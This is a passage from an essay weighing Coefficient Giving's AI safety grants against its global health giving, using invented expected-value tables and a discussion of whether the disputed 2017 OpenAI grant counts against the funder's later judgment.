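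One commenter found the explanation puzzling and named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million. The commenter pointed out that SFF hires people from the field for a month or two to judge applications, and that these people move millions of dollars on fairly simple reasoning. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop using it if it doesn't.

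A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that a good group might still want money because it was waiting for a review, preferred other donors, or had a next project that fell below the funder's standard. New staff would also spend much of their time deciding which organisations the field lacked and persuading people to start them, which takes far longer than answering applications. The two accounts are compatible, since existing groups may be able to use more money quickly while the projects Coefficient Giving most wants don't yet exist.

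The shortage also helps explain why so much money went to health. Coefficient Giving says relying on GiveWell lets it give large sums with little administrative work, and that health programmes are easier to expand than advocacy or scientific research. A funder that thought AI was the better cause might still send spare money to GiveWell if it had nobody to examine more AI grants. The $1 billion is therefore weak evidence that Coefficient Giving had lost confidence in its AI work.

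In 2025 the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI. The decision was about careers, so it does not show where donors were sending their money. Concentrating on one cause is easier to justify for careers than for donations, because most people can do only one full-time job, while a donor can split money between causes. It is also easier to justify for careers while the field is shorter of staff than of funds.

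Other causes may lose good recruits as a result. In an update on a programme that supports charitable giving and careers in global health, Open Philanthropy wrote that effective altruism's growing focus on catastrophic risks had made things harder for health projects. It added that groups helping people into such careers struggled to find money outside the movement, while groups that raise donations could appeal more widely. The programme's annual budget was $10 million, so even a large rise in grants to health charities would not necessarily replace the lost career advice.

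### The case for spreading the money

The acceleration critique gives donors a reason, separate from ordinary arguments about value for money, to spread their giving across causes. Oliver Habryka and Remmelt Ellen think that people worried about AI helped create the companies now racing to build it. A forum commenter who found this plausible thought it could make AI safety as a whole harmful on balance, but noted that it need not count against future work because the race has already started. A donor can therefore regret the OpenAI grant and still fund research into controlling existing systems.

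Spreading money across causes also makes sense if each additional dollar in a field does less good than the last. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving halved the standard for its own global health grants, from a year of healthy life for about $50 to a year for $100.

Under Open Philanthropy's default assumption, doubling the money in a field halves the value of the next dollar. If Coefficient Giving were the only AI safety funder, and nothing else had changed, its roughly sixfold increase in AI giving since 2024 would have cut the value of the next AI dollar to about a sixth. The next health dollar has lost only about half its value, so AI work would need to have become about three times as useful for other reasons to keep its earlier advantage over health.

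Supporters can reply that something like this has happened. Berger wrote in 2025 that models had become capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behaviour directly, so he expected technical safety research to achieve more per dollar. Nobody has shown that the improvement was threefold, but that wouldn't be absurd in a field whose subject has changed so much.

No one may be able to make comparisons this fine. In 2025, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each assessed a sample of the other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's grants came out about three times as cost-effective under its own method as under GiveWell's. These grants were in global health and wellbeing, where researchers can measure deaths or incomes. An estimate that ranks AI research above bed nets has much less evidence behind it.

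For this reason, Berger takes some comfort in GiveWell's grants, which pay for well-tested programmes. He sees modest extra value in funding these programmes alongside riskier work on policy and research. But Otis Reid, who leads Coefficient Giving's health work, thinks the cost-benefit comparison already accounts for these advantages, so counting them again would credit GiveWell twice.

Funding more causes does not protect charities from a fall in AI companies' shares. Coefficient Giving says that much of the future money it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never appear. It is increasing its health giving partly because of that expected money, so a crash could leave both health charities and AI safety groups with plans they cannot pay for. One commenter quoted by Chen said Anthropic employees seemed to think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. If that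 happened, donors with no AI shares would suffer too.

Health charities would be safer with donors whose wealth came from elsewhere. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it wants the field to depend less on any one funder, including itself, so that charities can survive if a funder changes course. It also thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as it is to be low or zero, and that waiting for certainty would waste good opportunities.

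The $1 billion also changes the choice for other donors. In *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suggested that they could now support different global health groups, because Coefficient Giving had covered most or all of what GiveWell expected to grant in 2026. Another answered that GiveWell could grant more if it received more. Coefficient Giving calls some donors moving away from GiveWell "perfectly rational", but thinks donors could easily overreact. If enough of them left, part of Coefficient Giving's money would only replace theirs.

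### An invented example

Suppose an AI grant does 10 units of good with probability *p* and 8 units of harm otherwise, while a health grant of the same size certainly does 1 unit of good. On average, the AI grant does 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) units of good, or 18*p* − 8. This is more than the health grant does only if *p* is above 0.5.

All the numbers here are invented, and changing them moves the threshold a long way.

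| AI grant if it helps | AI grant if it harms | Health grant | AI is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −8 | +1 | 0.50 |
| +10 | −2 | +1 | 0.25 |
| +10 | −20 | +1 | 0.70 |
| +10 | −8 | +3 | 0.61 |
| +10 | −8 | +0.5 | 0.47 |
| +1,000 | −800 | +1 | 0.445 |

Halving the value of the health grant, as might happen when health charities receive much more money, only slightly changes how confident a donor needs to be that an AI grant will do good. The size of the possible harm matters much more. A donor can accept a low chance of success if the worst the AI grant can do is waste some researchers' time, but needs to be fairly confident if it might help start another frontier AI company.

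The possible good and the possible harm are both a hundred times larger in the last row than in the first, but the threshold falls only from 0.50 to 0.445. Raising the stakes further can make the health grant look trivial, but it can't justify an AI grant that is expected to do harm, so the threshold will never fall below 0.444.

*p* also differs between kinds of AI grant. Buying shares from a frontier AI company gives it money and approval, so the purchase may well speed up AI. Policy research gives the company neither, though it may lead to a bad law. A pause campaign opposes the company directly, but it may provoke a backlash or, if Paul Christiano is right about unused computing power, end in a sudden jump. With the payoffs from the first row, a donor might estimate:

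| Use of the money | Invented *p* | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought from a frontier AI company | 0.20 | −4.4 |
| Policy research | 0.65 | +3.7 |
| Pause campaign | 0.55 | +1.9 |

Someone who divided money equally among the three would do an average of 0.4 units of good per grant, less than the health grant, but only because of the shares. Policy research and the pause campaign each do more good than the health grant. The donor would therefore do better to stop buying shares and fund the other two than to judge AI as a single cause and switch to health.

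Jaan Tallinn would surely put the first probability higher, since he thinks somebody else would have financed Anthropic. Christiano's argument would lower the third. Real grants also differ in how much good or harm they can do, and a policy report that nobody reads does no good or harm. But even if a donor accepts the acceleration critique in full, it applies mostly to investments in AI companies, and much less to grants for policy research or pause campaigns.

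### Whether old mistakes predict new ones

A bad grant of one kind does count against the others if the funder chose them all with the same poor judgment. Suppose a donor thinks a funder is equally likely to be a good judge, whose AI grants help 65 percent of the time, or a poor one, whose grants help 40 percent of the time. The donor then starts with *p*, the chance that an AI grant helps, at 0.525, just enough to choose AI in the original example. If one grant turns out harmful, the chance that the funder is a poor judge rises to 63 percent and *p* falls to 0.49, so the donor should choose health. If the next grant turns out well, *p* returns to 0.52.

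The two choices are so close that deciding between them depends heavily on whether the $30 million grant to OpenAI did harm, which is still disputed. It also depends on how much Coefficient Giving resembles the organisation that made the grant. Holden Karnofsky, who led the decision, has left. In March 2025 Berger wrote that, apart from himself and Emily Oehlsen, the leadership team was entirely different from the previous year's. But Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna still supply most of the money, and Moskovitz has defended the grant.

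In 2017, staff relied heavily on technical advisers when choosing grants, and some of those advisers worked at OpenAI. By 2026, a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. Quick approval is sensible if delay is the main danger, but it leaves less time to find out how a grant might do harm. Coefficient Giving says it shortened the process especially for grants that were clearly above its standard.

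Berger told Semafor that the early AI bets had "aged really well". The people who made them were right that AI would become important. One Coefficient Giving employee, who as a journalist in 2015 had criticised the movement's interest in AI, wrote in 2026 that he had been wrong and now trusted the movement's forecasts much more. A sceptical reader replied that the forecasters might have been right about AI without having done much to make it safer.

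The OpenAI grant shows why a funder's predictions should be assessed separately from the grants based on them. Open Philanthropy's staff correctly predicted in 2017 that OpenAI would matter a great deal, but critics doubt that giving it money and approval was a good way to act on that prediction. If the grant did speed OpenAI up, the company's importance would make the grant worse.

Open Philanthropy had planned a fuller review of the grant after three years, but Berger's annual reviews don't include one. Most of the AI mistakes he admits involve doing too little. He thinks his organisation spent too slowly on technical safety research, partly because earlier grants had been disappointing, and waited too long to hire someone to work on protecting AI models from theft. These admissions led to faster spending, but they don't show whether staff have become better at recognising grants that might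 do harm.

Berger's March 2026 letter instead describes successes, including the training programme MATS, which began with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and now takes around 100 people at a time. According to MATS, more than 80 percent of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security, and they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies. Ellen might see some of the same people as evidence of harm, since he believes that safety staff helped AI companies grow.

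In the discussion of Coefficient Giving's hiring, one commenter wrote that the OpenAI grant looked terrible in hindsight and that a public account of what went wrong would do more good than recruiting more talented people. The funder's comparison with GiveWell could be a model for this account. The funder let outsiders assess a sample of its grants, reported that they rated those grants much lower than its own staff did, and changed how it divided its money as a result. People who disagree as much as Ellen and Ryan Greenblatt could assess a sample of old AI grants, including the one to OpenAI, and estimate how much each had sped up AI and how much it had helped safety. They would probably still disagree, but donors could see whether they disagreed about OpenAI alone or about most of the sample.
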